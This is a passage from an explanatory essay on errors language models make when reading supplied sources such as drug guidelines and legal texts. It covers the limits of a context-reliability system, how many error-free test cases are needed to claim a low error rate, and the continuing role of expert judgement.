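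The system's gains vanished where the model lacked the knowledge. On 1,000 yes-or-no questions about housing law, 60% of which the models got wrong from memory, the system scored 2.0 with Qwen, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary prompt. Raising $\pi$ to 99% improved its score to 8.8, mostly by making it rely on the context again. On another set of questions, where the context was right and the models' memory was poor, the system only tied with the best existing method.

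This is a serious limit for specialist questions, because a model that doesn't know the tarvolin threshold can't use its memory to spot a misprint. The user also has to estimate $\pi$, and one value may not suit a whole document, because a guideline could be 99% accurate overall but much less reliable on a threshold that has just changed.

### What would show that the problem is closed?

Suppose a developer claims that its model no longer makes residual errors about drug thresholds. If the true error rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

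$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1%, the developer needs about 3,000 test cases with no errors. If the model makes one error, the developer needs about 4,750 cases in total.

Most of the tests described earlier are too small to show that supplying source text removes these errors completely. A perfect score on the 161 questions about explicit repeal in European law would still allow an error rate of 1.9%. Even if the physician in the heart guideline audit had found no mistakes in the 100 accepted claims, the error rate could have been 3%.

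The cases must also be independent and of the relevant type. Thirty rewordings of each of 100 guideline sentences make 3,000 prompts, but if the model treats every rewording alike, they amount to only 100 tests. A test that finds no errors in thresholds doesn't measure errors in exceptions or the strength of recommendations, which need their own 3,000 cases.

Experts would have to confirm that each passage settles its question and that each answer key is correct. If 1% of the keys were wrong, a perfect model would appear to fail about 30 of the 3,000 cases. The developer should also report how many questions the model declined to answer and repeat the test when the model changes.

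A single score for a whole search system doesn't show whether the system found the wrong text or misread the right text. *The Deterministic Horizon* describes an assistant for financial regulations with a faithfulness score of 0.82. This kind of score fell by 19.3% with poorer retrieval and by 15.9% with poorer generation, so either could have lowered the assistant's score. Testing with gold passages measures reading separately, and the accuracy of the sources needs its own check.

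### Better models and expert judgement

We can reasonably expect better models to make reading errors negligible. No theorem described here sets a minimum rate for misreading a clear sentence. Larger models used the source texts much better than small ones in the European law test, and extended reasoning helped with exceptions. Developers can also generate many practice cases and have a program calculate the correct answers, as was done in the tests of invented rules.

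Better models could also catch some source errors by comparing editions, looking up corrections or noticing that a threshold is implausible. Models that still make mistakes are useful if they are more reliable than the people who would otherwise do the reading. Progress has not been steady, though, as the FACTS Grounding scores showed.

The main argument for expert judgement is that the passage doesn't contain all the relevant information. Even if a model interprets the tarvolin sentence perfectly, the sentence doesn't include whether a patient's dialysis is temporary or whether the hospital follows a different guideline. The text alone also can't establish how reliable it is, and Pham and Tran's system depends on a person or another source to estimate that.

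Someone must also decide how certain the model should be before it answers. Pham and Tran's 50% cut-off is appropriate only if a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good. If a wrong answer about a dose does more harm than that, the cut-off should be higher. Xu and colleagues argue that safety-critical decisions also involve human values, which they consider harder to compute than correctness.

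As models get better at reading sources, experts' time is better spent choosing and applying those sources than rereading every sentence. For example, an expert can check that a guideline is current, that it covers the patient and that its threshold is not a misprint.
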